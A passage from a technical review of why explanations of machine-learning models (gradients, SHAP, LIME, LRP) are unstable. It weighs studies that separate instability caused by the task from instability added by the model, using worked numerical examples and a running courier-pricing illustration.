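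In another experiment, they added a term to adversarial training that directly affects how much explanations change under random noise:

λ × ‖E(x + noise) − E(x)‖

A positive λ trains the network to keep its explanations steady, and a negative λ does the opposite. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network scored 1.3 with a large positive λ, 6.9 without the λ term and 7.6 with a negative λ. All three versions correctly classified about 65% of ordinary images and 35% of attacked images. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that explanation robustness and classification robustness may not be strongly correlated.

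The network trained with a term to keep its explanations stable got the worst score, probably because the term also made the explanations of all images more alike. Before the attack, the average distance to the target was only 3.6, compared with 16.9 without the term, so the attack had less distance to cover. A network with stable explanations can therefore score low on this measure.

The three networks did the same task equally well on any reading of the score, so the task can't account for the large differences in their explanations. The robustness of their classifications can't account for them either. The rippling model also combines a steady output with an erratic gradient.

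Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, used it on networks that predict whether students will succeed in a course, with data on 15,000 students in six courses. The explanations became more consistent, with fewer important features that varied less, and accuracy stayed the same. The inconsistency that concerned Swamy came largely from the networks' random initial weights, so this is weaker evidence about explanations for two nearly identical students.

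### Training for stable top features

Most users see only the few most important features, so Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, trained networks to keep the same features at the top. They prove that two features can't swap ranks if the input moves by no more than

(gap between their attributions) / (fastest rate at which that gap can change)

For example, if one feature's gradient is 0.2 larger than another's, and this gap can change by at most 4 for each unit the input moves, the ranking is safe within a distance of 0.05. One can therefore protect a ranking by widening the gap or by reducing the curvature. Their method, R2ET, does both by training the network to reduce

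classification error − λ₁ × (total gap between the top k features and the rest) + λ₂ × (size of the Hessian)

At each step, the method protects the features that ranked highest at the previous step, so no one has to specify in advance which features should rank highest.

Chen, Guo and colleagues then attacked the rankings without changing the predictions. For MNIST, an ordinary network kept 59.0% of its top 50 pixels on average, while one trained with R2ET kept 85.7%. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 66.5% and 75.0%, and a variant of R2ET that concentrates on the features closest to the cut-off kept 78.0%. Accuracy, measured by AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), hardly changed. The ordinary networks scored 0.99 for MNIST and 0.87 for CIFAR-10, and no reported alternative scored below 0.99 and 0.86 respectively.

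These results are stronger evidence than the TRADES experiment that the instability came from the model rather than the task. The explanations withstood deliberate attacks much better and the model lost almost no accuracy, so the task can't have required most of the original instability.

However, high curvature was only part of the problem. On MNIST, penalising curvature alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and 85.2% of the top pixels survived. But on a banking dataset with 18 features, the same penalty reduced the share of top features that survived from 83.0% to 78.4%, while widening the gaps alone raised it to 100%. In networks trained with R2ET on the COMPAS data, the number of steps an attacker needed to swap a pair of features correlated strongly with the average gap (0.89) but barely with curvature (0.06).

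A wide gap can keep the ranking stable while the attributions change considerably. The training also favours networks that rely on particular features. If distance in kilometres and driving time carry nearly the same information, R2ET could push a network to rely on one of them, and the explanations would be stable whichever one it was. The improvement shows that the earlier disagreement was unnecessary, but it does not show that the target function depends on the features now ranked highest.

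### Identical labels, unrelated gradients

An analyst can train many models in the ordinary way, rather than design a smoother one, and compare those that perform equally well. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that such models can have very different gradients even if they give every input the same label.

Their theorem starts with any classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, and any unrelated function g that is continuous, bounded and made of differentiable pieces. It constructs a new classifier that gives the same labels as the original but has the gradient of g almost everywhere. The label depends only on whether the classifier's score is positive or negative, which makes the construction simple:

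1. Divide the inputs into regions according to the original classifier's labels.
2. In each positive region, add a constant to g that is large enough to make it positive everywhere.
3. In each negative region, subtract a constant that is large enough to make it negative everywhere.
4. In a thin strip along each boundary, shrink the score towards zero so that it passes smoothly from one sign to the other.

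Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a gradient, so outside the strips the new classifier has the same gradient as g. The strips can be arbitrarily thin.

Suppose the original classifier labels an input positive when x₁ > 0, and let g = sin(x₂). The new score is sin(x₂) + 1.1 when x₁ > 0 and sin(x₂) − 1.1 otherwise. The labels still depend only on x₁, but the score's gradient away from the boundary is (0, cos x₂). A gradient explanation would attribute the prediction entirely to x₂, which has no effect on any label.

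The theorem covers labels, not the scores behind them. When the output is a number that has to be right, such as a price, accuracy limits the model's average slope over longer distances, as the courier example showed. Accuracy limits a classifier's slope much less. The theorem also shows only that such models exist, and ordinary training might never produce one.

To find out what training does produce, Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. Networks trained on the same dataset differed either in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, or in a single example left out of the training data. The researchers compared the gradients that different networks gave for the same input and, as a baseline, the gradients that one network gave for unrelated inputs. The table shows the average share of the top five features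 that two explanations had in common.

| Dataset | Unrelated inputs, same network | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training example left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Epileptic seizures | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| US incomes | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| Taiwanese credit | 55% | 76% | 91% |

The seizure networks were about 97.5% accurate, and networks with different seeds gave conflicting predictions for only 6% of the test cases. Yet explanations of the same recording from two networks shared no more top features than explanations of two unrelated recordings from one network. Each recording's 178 features are successive readings of brain activity, so some of the disagreement may be between neighbouring readings that carry similar information. Explanations from the income networks agreed far more, so the problem is much worse on some datasets than on others.

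Averaging the gradients of several networks made the explanations more consistent. On some key measures, averaged explanations agreed with each other about twice as much as explanations from single networks did, and agreement kept rising with group size up to 20 networks, the largest tested. Averaging cancels much of what differs between networks and keeps what they have in common.

### How equally accurate models come to disagree

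Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied the same problem with Shapley values on two credit datasets and one dataset of car-insurance claims. They used the same random samples to explain every model, so sampling noise could not cause differences between the models' explanations.

For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models of three kinds (logistic regressions and two types of neural network) and kept the best 36. They also trained the best single design 100 times with different seeds. Then they explained every kept model's predictions for 1,000 people and compared the explanations in pairs.

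| How often two models' explanations of the same person differed | Same design, different seeds | Best 36 models of any design |
|---|---|---|
| Different top three features, or a different sign on one | 36–72% | 60–84% |
| A top-three feature counted for the person in one explanation and against them in the other | 0.2–8% | 7–47% |

The ranges cover the three datasets and two versions of the Shapley value. The measure in the first row is strict because it counts a swap between two nearly tied features as a disagreement. The reversals in the second row are harder to dismiss. These reversals were much rarer among networks of the same design, so retraining one design is a poor way to judge how much good models can disagree.

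Models that agreed in their predictions did not reliably agree in their explanations. On two of the datasets, variation in the predictions for a person had little correlation with variation in the explanations, and on the third the correlation was weak to moderate.

Brunet and colleagues also worked out when a linear model's explanation can reverse. Suppose one accepts any model whose average squared error is within ε of the best. If the features are independent, the weight of feature k can be anywhere in an interval of width

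2 √( ε / (average of xₖ² + α) )

centred on its best value, where α is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With ε = 0.01, an average xₖ² of 1 and no penalty, the width is 0.2. Any weight whose best value is less than 0.1 from zero could therefore be positive in one acceptable model and negative in another.

Correlated features make reversals easier. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, each weight can move about 0.71 in either direction instead of 0.1, because a change in one weight largely offsets a change in the other. The data then only weakly constrain how credit is divided between the features, so the division varies from model to model.

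*Can we Agree?* (2023) found that larger data samples substantially increased agreement between the explanations of different high-performing models. It also found that better performance did not always come with better agreement.

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) asked whether the explanations of equally accurate models vary smoothly or fall into distinct groups. For each of ten random splits of a breast-cancer dataset, Bensmail trained 1,000 logistic regressions, varying how strongly training penalised large weights. Each model's explanation was the average size of its SHAP values across the test set. A clustering algorithm found two groups of explanations in every split, and the models in both groups had practically the same accuracy, around 96–97%. When the penalty was fixed, the algorithm found only one group. Results on the COMPAS data were similar.

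The evidence for two distinct groups is weak. Before clustering, Bensmail subtracted the average explanation and rescaled each result to the same length. Doing this to numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 turns each one into −1 or 1, which creates two groups from a continuous range. The control with a fixed penalty also adds little evidence. The training procedure involved no randomness, so 1,000 runs with the same data and penalty should all produce the same model.

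Bensmail argues that the groups don't simply reflect the penalty, because both contain models from nearly the whole range of penalties. That argument is hard to reconcile with the set-up, since this kind of logistic regression has only one best solution for a given dataset and penalty. *EvoXplain* better supports the more modest claim that a routine choice during tuning can change the explanation without changing the accuracy.

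It also reports that, for one tumour, representative models from the two groups gave probabilities of malignancy of 72% and 4%, although their overall accuracy was similar. Before comparing explanations across models, an analyst should therefore check that the models give similar predictions for the inputs in question.

### Separating shared changes from model-specific ones

All these comparisons between separately trained models look at explanations of the same input. To find out why explanations of two nearly identical inputs disagree, one has to compare how much the explanation changes between the inputs in each model. For model m, let

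Δₘ = Eₘ(x′) − Eₘ(x)

The average of these changes over M models is the shared change. The variation around that average is specific to the individual models, and one can measure it by

spread = √[ Σ ‖Δₘ − average change‖² / (M − 1) ]

Even if the models' changes had nothing in common, their average would typically have a length of about spread / √M. A shared change is convincing only if its length is well above this noise level.

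The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Five models have learned the task y = x₁, each with a ripple of the same size that starts at a different point in its cycle:

fₘ = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂ + pₘ)

The starting points pₘ are 0°, 80°, 130°, 200° and 290°. No starting point suits the task better than another, and no model's error exceeds 0.01. Five other models learned the switching task from limited data, so each switches from distance to volume at a slightly different weight. The table shows how the gradient changes between the usual pairs of inputs, which are (1, 0) and (1, 0.00314) for the ripples, and 2.99 and 3.01 kg for the parcels.

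| Model | Rippling models: change for x₂ | Switching models: weight at the switch | Switching models: change for distance and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.0 | 2.995 kg | −1, +1 |
| 2 | −3.5 | 2.998 kg | −1, +1 |
| 3 | +12.9 | 3.001 kg | −1, +1 |
| 4 | +18.8 | 3.004 kg | −1, +1 |
| 5 | −6.8 | 3.020 kg | 0, 0 |
| Average change | +0.3 | | −0.8, +0.8 |
| Spread | 15.6 | | 0.63 |
| Noise level | 7.0 | | 0.28 |

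In the rippling models, the average change has a length of 0.3, far below the noise level of 7.0. The individual changes are large, but they point in different directions and almost cancel. In the switching models, the average change has a length of 1.13, four times the noise level. These changes point in broadly the same direction, moving credit from distance to volume.

An analyst cannot tell from the size of a change in a single model whether other models share it. With only the first model of each kind, the analyst would see a change of 20 in the rippling model and 1.4 in the other, and might conclude that the rippling model's change was the one worth explaining.

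The comparison can miss a real switch if the inputs are too close together. None of the five models switches between 2.9999 and 3.0001 kg, because the training data don't locate the switch that precisely. Each model's explanation therefore stays the same for both parcels, although the correct explanation changes. Inputs that are further apart solve this problem, but they are more likely to differ in other ways.

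Large ripples can also hide a switch. Suppose the five switching models also had these ripples in distance, and the two parcels differed by 0.00314 in distance as well as in weight. The switch would change the slope for distance by 1, while the ripples would change it by up to 20 in either direction. With a spread of 15.6, one would need nearly 1,000 models to reduce the noise level to 0.5. With SHAP, five models would be plenty, because the ripples could change each SHAP value by at most 0.02, while the switch would move about 2.5 units of credit from distance to volume.

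The average can mislead if half the models shift credit towards a feature and half shift it away. It is then close to zero, as it is for random ripples, but the models may have learned two different ways of doing the task. The individual changes are therefore worth examining too.

### Flaws that models share

A large shared change is evidence that the task is the cause only if the models would not all make the same mistake. Suppose all five rippling models had started at 0°. Each would show a change of −20, with zero spread. This would look even more convincing than the result for the switching task, but the models would share the change only because of how the analyst built them.

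Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, illustrates how easily an analyst could end up with such a set. On 20 datasets, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave perfectly matching explanations when only the random seed changed. Thackshanaramana concludes that training variance explains none of the disagreement between models. But XGBoost's default settings use almost no randomness, so a new seed probably produced the same model again, with the same mistakes.

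How much a new seed changes the explanations depends on the type of model. In another of Thackshanaramana's tests, explanations from neural networks had an average rank correlation of only 0.55 with each other, just above their correlation of 0.51 with explanations from tree-based or linear models.

Comparing different types of model is a better safeguard. In the main experiment, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based methods and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared SHAP values for inputs on which all five agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Models of the same type evidently share tendencies that other types do not. For example, a set of decision trees could all show a jump that comes from their stepped outputs rather than from the task.

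These figures may overstate the gap between types. The trees and the logistic regression needed different versions of SHAP, and the logistic regression was less accurate (79.2% versus 81.8–82.7%). When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap between the two correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Much of the original gap may have come from SHAP, or LIME's straight-line fits may hide real differences between the models.

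The explanation method can also cause a change that all the models share. For example, if one of LIME's bins ends at 3 kg, every model's explanations can change there, and adding more models won't reveal that LIME is the cause.

Errors in the data are harder to deal with. If a clerk mistypes one price, several flexible models may all learn the same false jump. Retraining them without that record, as Black and colleagues did with single examples, would show how much the jump depends on it. But if the clerk misread the tariff and entered the wrong price for every parcel above 3 kg, all the models would learn the error, whatever their type. Measures computed directly from the data, such as the distance between classes, don't depend on the type of model, but the clerk's error would affect them too.

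## Measuring the task independently of the model

One measure of task complexity that needs no model is the distance between examples with different labels. If the closest such pair is far apart, an accurate model's output can change gradually between them.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if examples with different labels are always at least 2r apart. They measured the separation of four image datasets by finding each image's nearest neighbour of a different class in the training set. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

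| Dataset | Change per pixel in a typical attack | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every dataset, the smallest distance between classes is at least three times the size of the changes attackers usually make. But that distance depends on a single pair of images, so one wrong label can make it far too small. The SVHN training set contained the same image under more than one label, which would have made the distance zero, so Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images to get the figure in the table.

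They also prove that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and smooth. With two classes, its score is

f(x) = [distance from x to the nearest negative example − distance from x to the nearest positive example] / 2r

and it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The proof takes three steps.

1. If x moves a certain distance, neither of the two distances in the formula can change by more than that. The score therefore changes by at most 1/r times the distance moved.
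2. At a positive example, the nearest positive example is 0 away and the nearest negative one is at least 2r away, so the score is at least 1. At a negative example it is at most −1.
3. A move of less than r changes the score by less than 1, so it can't change the predicted class.

For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, so such a classifier would withstand attacks more than three times the usual size. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study was 93.8% accurate on normal images and 0% accurate on attacked ones, even though the classes are far enough apart to allow a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost in robust training also results from current training methods.

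The proof assumes that we know every image a class can contain. With only a training set, the formula gives a new image the label of its nearest example, which may well be wrong. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the practical difficulty is learning robust classifiers that also work on new data, and stresses how much training data this takes. Curated photographs are also an easy case. In drug discovery, the separation between classes would be tiny, because changing one atom can change a molecule's potency a hundredfold.

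### The same label for different reasons

Separation limits how abruptly the outcome has to change, but it doesn't determine which features the outcome depends on. Suppose we only need to label the courier's parcels "cheap" if the price is below 5 and "expensive" otherwise, and every parcel's distance and volume are either both 2 or both 8. Cheap and expensive parcels are then at least 6 apart, so the classes are well separated. But at 3 kg the price still switches from depending on distance to depending on volume.

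Nobody could discover the switch from these parcels, because distance and volume always imply the same label. A model that used distance at every weight would label them all correctly. If we add two parcels with a distance of 2 and a volume of 8, one weighing 2.99 kg and the other 3.01 kg, the lighter one is cheap and the heavier one is expensive. The separation then falls to 0.02, measured as before by the largest difference in any feature. An analyst who suspects a switch should therefore look for examples near it in which the competing features imply different labels.

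Even the smooth classifier in the proof can have unstable gradients. With one positive example at (0, 0), two negative ones at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and straight-line distance, r = 2. The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) both score 0.43, but they have different nearest negative examples. The gradient is (−0.10, −0.41) at the first input and (−0.41, −0.10) at the second, so the two features swap order of importance.

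The SHAP values would hardly change, because they depend on how fast the score changes, and the proof limits that rate to 1/r. By Khan and colleagues' argument, neither SHAP value can differ by more than 0.014 between these two inputs. A large separation is therefore a good reason to doubt that the task requires unstable SHAP values, but it gives little reason to expect stable gradients.

### Counting the changes that matter in a text

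Pixel distances have no counterpart in text, where a single word can reverse the meaning. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, instead count the separate places where a change would alter the outcome. The idea comes from the theory of functions on strings of 1s and −1s. There, the sensitivity of f at the input x is

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which flipping xᵢ alone changes f(x)

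The table applies this to three functions of three positions. In the first, one position acts as a keyword and alone determines the output. The second is a small version of the switching task. The third, parity, is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd.

| Function | Positions that matter at (−1, 1, 1) | Positions that matter at (1, 1, 1) | Average sensitivity over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
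| Keyword: x₂ | second | second | 1 |
| Switch: x₂ if x₁ = −1, and x₃ if x₁ = 1 | second | third | 1.5 |
| Parity: x₁x₂x₃ | all three | all three | 3 |

A highly sensitive function doesn't necessarily have unstable explanations. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, since any single flip reverses its output. But if SHAP averages over the unknown positions, it gives each position a third of parity's output, so any two inputs with the same output get the same explanation. The switch is half as sensitive on average, but its SHAP values change from (0, 0.75, 0.25) to (0, 0.25, 0.75) between the two inputs in the table, even though its output is 1 for both.

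At these two inputs, the switch has a sensitivity of 1, the same as the keyword, so the change is visible only in the list of positions that matter. That list comes from the target function rather than from a model.

Real words can't be flipped, and most random replacements make no sense. Hahn and colleagues therefore had a language model suggest ten plausible replacements for a part of the text, and measured how much the label varied across them, on a scale from −1 to 1. They divided the text into parts and added up the variances. The block sensitivity is the largest total that any division gives:

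bs(f, x) = max over divisions P₁, …, Pₖ of Σ Var( f(X), where X agrees with x outside Pᵢ )

One film review in the paper praises a "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". When one adjective is removed, the language model suggests more praise based on the others, so the label's variance is zero. Another review describes a "painfully funny ode to bad behavior". The model's suggestions for replacing "funny" included both "bleak" and "honest", and the label's variance was 0.58. The block sensitivity was 0.93 for the first review and 1.88 for the second.

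Across 15 language tasks, those that involved sorting reviews and similar texts had low sensitivity. Three tasks that require reasoning, such as deciding whether a passage implies a statement, had the highest average sensitivity. Simple models did worse on more sensitive tasks. The correlation between a task's sensitivity and a model's improvement over guessing was −0.82 for a recurrent network without pretraining and −0.05 for RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model. A task can therefore be sensitive without being difficult for a strong model.

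Hahn and colleagues could not look up the true label of every altered text, so they used RoBERTa's predictions. This would be circular if RoBERTa were the model whose robustness was in question, because its own erratic behaviour would count as a property of the task. A weak model can lead to underestimating the task's sensitivity. The recurrent network, which did no better than chance on the passage task, gave nearly every passage the same low sensitivity.

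As a check, people labeled the altered versions of 60 film reviews and 30 passages. The sensitivities based on their labels correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with those based on RoBERTa. For the passages, human labels gave somewhat lower sensitivities than RoBERTa did, which suggests that RoBERTa added some sensitivity of its own. In a second experiment, 30 people rewrote texts to reverse the label, and they again found more separate places to do so in the passages than in the reviews.

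The same procedure could test whether the task accounts for conflicting explanations of two similar texts. People would label a few dozen altered versions of each text. If changes to the same words reversed the label in both, the task would not account for the conflict.

### When the target function is known

The target function of a simulation is already known, so it doesn't have to be estimated. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, used a chemical simulation of steelmaking in an electric arc furnace. The task was to predict the share of carbon in the steel from settings and measurements such as the power of the arc, the flow of oxygen and the temperature of the molten metal. Because the simulation is a computer program, they could differentiate it to find the true effect of each input on the carbon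 share. They also used a simple two-input polynomial, whose slopes are easy to calculate.

They trained models on about 10,000 simulated samples with increasing amounts of noise and compared the explanations with the true slopes. The score was 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.55 for explanations of random data. Slope-based explanations were closer to the truth when the model predicted better. On the polynomial, linear regression missed most of the relationships, while a group of neural networks and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did well when there was little noise.

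A single gradient was often not enough. Averaging gradients over ten neighbouring inputs gave better results, as expected if accuracy constrains only a model's broad slope.

LIME and SHAP scored badly even without noise. Kantz and colleagues attribute this partly to their score, which favours methods that measure slopes. The formula is harsher than that suggests, because it multiplies every attribution by the feature's value before comparing it with the truth. This converts slopes into contributions, but SHAP values are already contributions.

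In one example, y = x₁ + 0.5x₂, both features average zero, and the input is (−2, 1). Multiplying the true slopes (1, 0.5) by the input gives (−2, 0.5), so x₂ has the higher value. The correct SHAP values are also (−2, 0.5), but the formula multiplies them by the input too, which gives (4, 0.5) and makes x₁ higher. The formula then rescales each explanation to run from 0 to 1. With only two features, this preserves only their order, so the correct SHAP explanation gets the worst possible score.

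Kantz and colleagues scored each input separately, but a known target function also makes it possible to divide up a disagreement between two inputs:

change in the model's explanation = change in the target function's explanation + change added by the model

Applying the same explanation method to the target function gives the first term on the right. In the earlier switching model with a ripple in distance, the slope for distance can fall from 11 to −10 between a 2.99 kg parcel and a 3.01 kg parcel sent 0.00314 further, while the true slope falls from 1 to 0. The task accounts for 1 of the total fall of 21, and the model accounts for the other 20. If the explanation method samples at random, its noise adds a third term.

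Many benchmarks of explanation methods use synthetic data, but they don't all define ground truth the same way. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features responsible for the label in the data from the features that influence the model. They use the model's features as ground truth, measuring each part's influence by removing it from the input and recording how much the model's output changes. They tested nine explanation methods on images, tables and time series and found significant limitations.

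*XAI-Units* (2025) makes the two kinds of truth coincide by pairing each synthetic dataset with a hand-built, perfectly accurate model. A trained model might reach the same labels in another way, so an explanation could look wrong merely because it was faithful to that model. The design is good for testing explanation methods, but it can't show how rough trained models are because it doesn't include any.

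*AGOP-IxG* (2026) derives its ground truth from the task. In one of its datasets, only five of 20 features matter. Each of three classes has its own score, such as sin(x₀) + x₁² for the first and x₂x₃ + x₄ for the second, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The benchmark finds the score's true slope for each feature by moving that feature 0.0001 up and down and recording how the score changes.

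But the network is trained only on the labels, and Black and colleagues showed that classifiers predicting identical labels can have very different gradients. Even a perfect classifier's gradients could therefore differ from the benchmark's ground truth. Tasks with a numerical outcome, like the furnace, are less prone to this problem.

The software described in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) could produce suitable pairs of time series. It adds a distinctive feature to a background signal and records the feature's location. One could move the feature by a single time step and know that the explanation should move by one step too. The record doesn't include how much credit each point deserves, so one can't use it to test the sizes of the attributions.

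### Changing the task and keeping the training the same

For real tasks without a known target function, researchers can train the same kind of model in the same way on different tasks. If explanations are much less stable on one task, something about that task may be responsible. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) did this with text in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They built on *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024), which found that when models are trained on the same French news articles with different random seeds, the explanations of their predictions can differ greatly.

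For each task, Loncour and colleagues trained 200 models that differed only in the seed. They kept models with statistically similar accuracy and explained only texts that all of these models labelled the same way. The explanation method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes credit back through the network's layers until it reaches the words. It involves no random sampling, so the differences had to come from the models. For each text, they measured

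agreement = average over models of the correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others

A value of 1 means that all the models gave credit in the same pattern, and unrelated explanations score about 0.

In the simplest task, one class of ten-word sentences contained the name "John" and the other contained "James". Agreement was almost perfect, with nearly all the credit on the name. Shuffling the words lowered agreement slightly. When a random word replaced "James" in the second class, the models were still perfectly accurate, but agreement for that class fell to around 0.7. The absence of "John" defines these texts, and LRP can't give credit to a missing word.

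The last comparison used two tasks with real texts. Models sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into astrophysics and mathematics with 99.8% accuracy, and French press articles into news and opinion with about 96% accuracy. Loncour and colleagues report that the task affected agreement the most, the class less and word order the least. They suggest that the abstracts are easier because the two subjects have distinctive vocabularies, while the press articles require a deeper understanding of how words relate.

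*Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (Loncour, 2025), an earlier master's thesis by the same first author, seems to contradict this. It concludes that a task's difficulty is "decoupled" from the stability of its explanations. The thesis compared the French press articles with French film reviews, using 100 similarly accurate models for each task and 60 texts from each. The reviews were harder, with an accuracy of 87.5% against 90.9%, but for many pairs of texts the difference in agreement was within the margin of error. Agreement for the reviews was around 0.5.

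The thesis also includes versions of the "John" task. When the other class had no name, models were at least 99% accurate, but agreement for that class averaged only about 0.6 and fell as low as 0.45 for some texts. So explanations were almost as unstable on a trivial task as on the film reviews.

The two results are compatible because agreement can differ between tasks even if accuracy doesn't predict the difference. The thesis does conflict with the later paper's suggestion that the higher accuracy on abstracts helps explain their more stable explanations. The "John" task shows that high accuracy can occur with low agreement.

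Neither study can show how much difficulty matters in general, because each compares only two real tasks. In the later study, the texts also differed in length and language, with the English abstracts averaging 148 tokens (words or parts of words) and the French press articles averaging 339. Loncour and colleagues acknowledge that both differences may have played a role. The two languages also required different pretrained models, RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French.

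In the thesis's "John" and "James" task, agreement was slightly but consistently lower for 50-word texts than for 10-word ones, because each extra word received a little random credit. Length is less likely to distort the thesis's comparison of press articles and reviews, since both were in French and Loncour shortened the articles to at most 100 tokens.

Like the earlier comparisons of retrained models, both studies look at explanations of the same text, not of two similar texts. In the switching task, accurate models would agree perfectly with one another at each weight, 2.99 kg and 3.01 kg, but every model's explanation would change completely between the two.

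Conversely, if half the models rely on distance in kilometres and half on driving time, agreement is poor, but each model may give neighbouring parcels the same explanation. Low agreement shows that the task allows more than one explanation of an input, but not whether the task requires the explanation to change between two inputs.

The "John" and "James" sentences contain nearly identical pairs, because Loncour used the same sentences for both names. Replacing "John" with "James" reverses the correct label, so the target function changes about as abruptly as it can. But in both versions the explanation assigns nearly all the credit to the name, which is in the same place. An abrupt change in the label need not change the explanation if the same part of the input determines the label in both cases.

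### Comparing models with people

Asking people to explain their own decisions is another way to learn about a task without relying on a model. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, had 42 French speakers read short newspaper excerpts, classify each as news or opinion, and highlight the words that decided their choice. For ten excerpts, five from each class, they compared the highlights with LRP explanations from 100 CamemBERT models that differed only in the random seed.

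People agreed with each other more than the models did about the single most important word, but the models agreed more when Bogaert and colleagues counted all the words. People highlighted a few long phrases, while the models spread importance across many separate words.

The models' explanations were more consistent for news than for opinion. As more words were included, agreement levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. People, however, were slightly more consistent for opinion. If opinion pieces were harder to explain, people should also have agreed less about them. The models' lower agreement on opinion is therefore probably due more to how they classify the texts, or how LRP distributes relevance among the words, than to the task.

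This evidence is only suggestive. The difference for people was small, and the researchers chose the ten excerpts from those that all 26 annotators in an earlier group had assigned to the same class. The explanations also differed in format, since people could mark a word with one of three colours or leave it blank, while LRP gives every word a number. Converting the models' numbers to the same four levels brought their agreement closer to people's, although Bogaert and colleagues warn that grouping values can change the correlations.

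The newspaper had published one excerpt as opinion, and all 42 people classified it that way, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. The explanations for those 57 models gave the most weight to a verb inside a quotation. The explanations for the other 43 gave the most weight to part of a French phrase meaning "to be right to", which was also the people's first choice. The readers found nothing ambiguous in the excerpt, so the conflicting explanations came from differences in what the models had learned in separate training runs.

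## Whether an unstable explanation is a failure

Two people can agree on why an explanation is unstable but disagree about whether it has failed, because one wants it to describe the model and the other wants it to describe the task. The rippling model's gradient, for example, correctly describes how the model's output changes when its input changes slightly, but it misdescribes the task.

### Debugging a model or understanding the world

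At the end of their 2018 stability experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise. The object matters in every image, while the influence of the noise varies. They ask whether an explanation should include the noisy pixels.

Their answer depends on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging the classifier wants to trace its outputs back to its inputs exactly, so the explanation should include any noise that influenced the prediction. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation limited to the features the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood. For this purpose, they argue, the explanation may need to be even more stable than the model.

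Ye and Farnia (2024) make the same distinction in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. They mention a study that used saliency maps to find the region of eye photographs related to anaemia. A map that changed whenever someone retrained the network on a new sample of patients would be a poor guide to anaemia, though it might still help a developer find out why the network misclassified a photograph.

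In the switching task, both a developer studying the model and a student of the courier's prices need an explanation that changes, because the change occurs in both the model and the tariff. The two purposes conflict only over instability that the model adds. The advice to keep only consistently used features also fails here, because a correct model uses neither distance nor volume consistently around 3 kg. An explanation that followed the advice would leave out both features that set the price.

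### Stability as evidence of something real

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, develops the remark about understanding the phenomenon. Hancox-Li calls an explanation robust if one can reach it in several at least partly independent ways, and gives three reasons from the philosophy of science for treating robustness as evidence that an explanation reflects a real pattern:

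- If models with different assumptions lead to the same explanation, it doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ.
- If a slightly different input leads to the same explanation, small measurement errors don't matter.
- Several independent methods are unlikely to all be wrong together. For example, a single method with ten steps that each go wrong 2% of the time fails about 18% of the time. Three independent methods that each fail 20% of the time all fail together only 0.8% of the time.

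The last calculation is valid only if the models are independent, and models trained on the same data are not. Hancox-Li acknowledges that it is hard to say what counts as independent and leaves open how far the idea applies to equally accurate models.

Hancox-Li also expects similar phenomena to have similar explanations, except in a few chaotic systems. This is too strong, because the courier's tariff and activity cliffs in chemistry are exceptions too, and neither is chaotic. But a change in the explanation still counts as robust if independently trained models all show it.

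Measurement error also matters when the switch is real. If the courier's scales are accurate only to 0.05 kg, a parcel recorded as 2.99 kg may weigh more than 3 kg. The explanation is then correct for the recorded weight but may be wrong for the actual weight, and its instability is a useful warning of this.

Hancox-Li partly disagrees with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola about debugging. An explanation of a model's erratic behaviour helps a developer check that the model works as its mathematics implies. But a developer who wants to improve the model, by choosing better features or collecting new data, needs to know which patterns are real.

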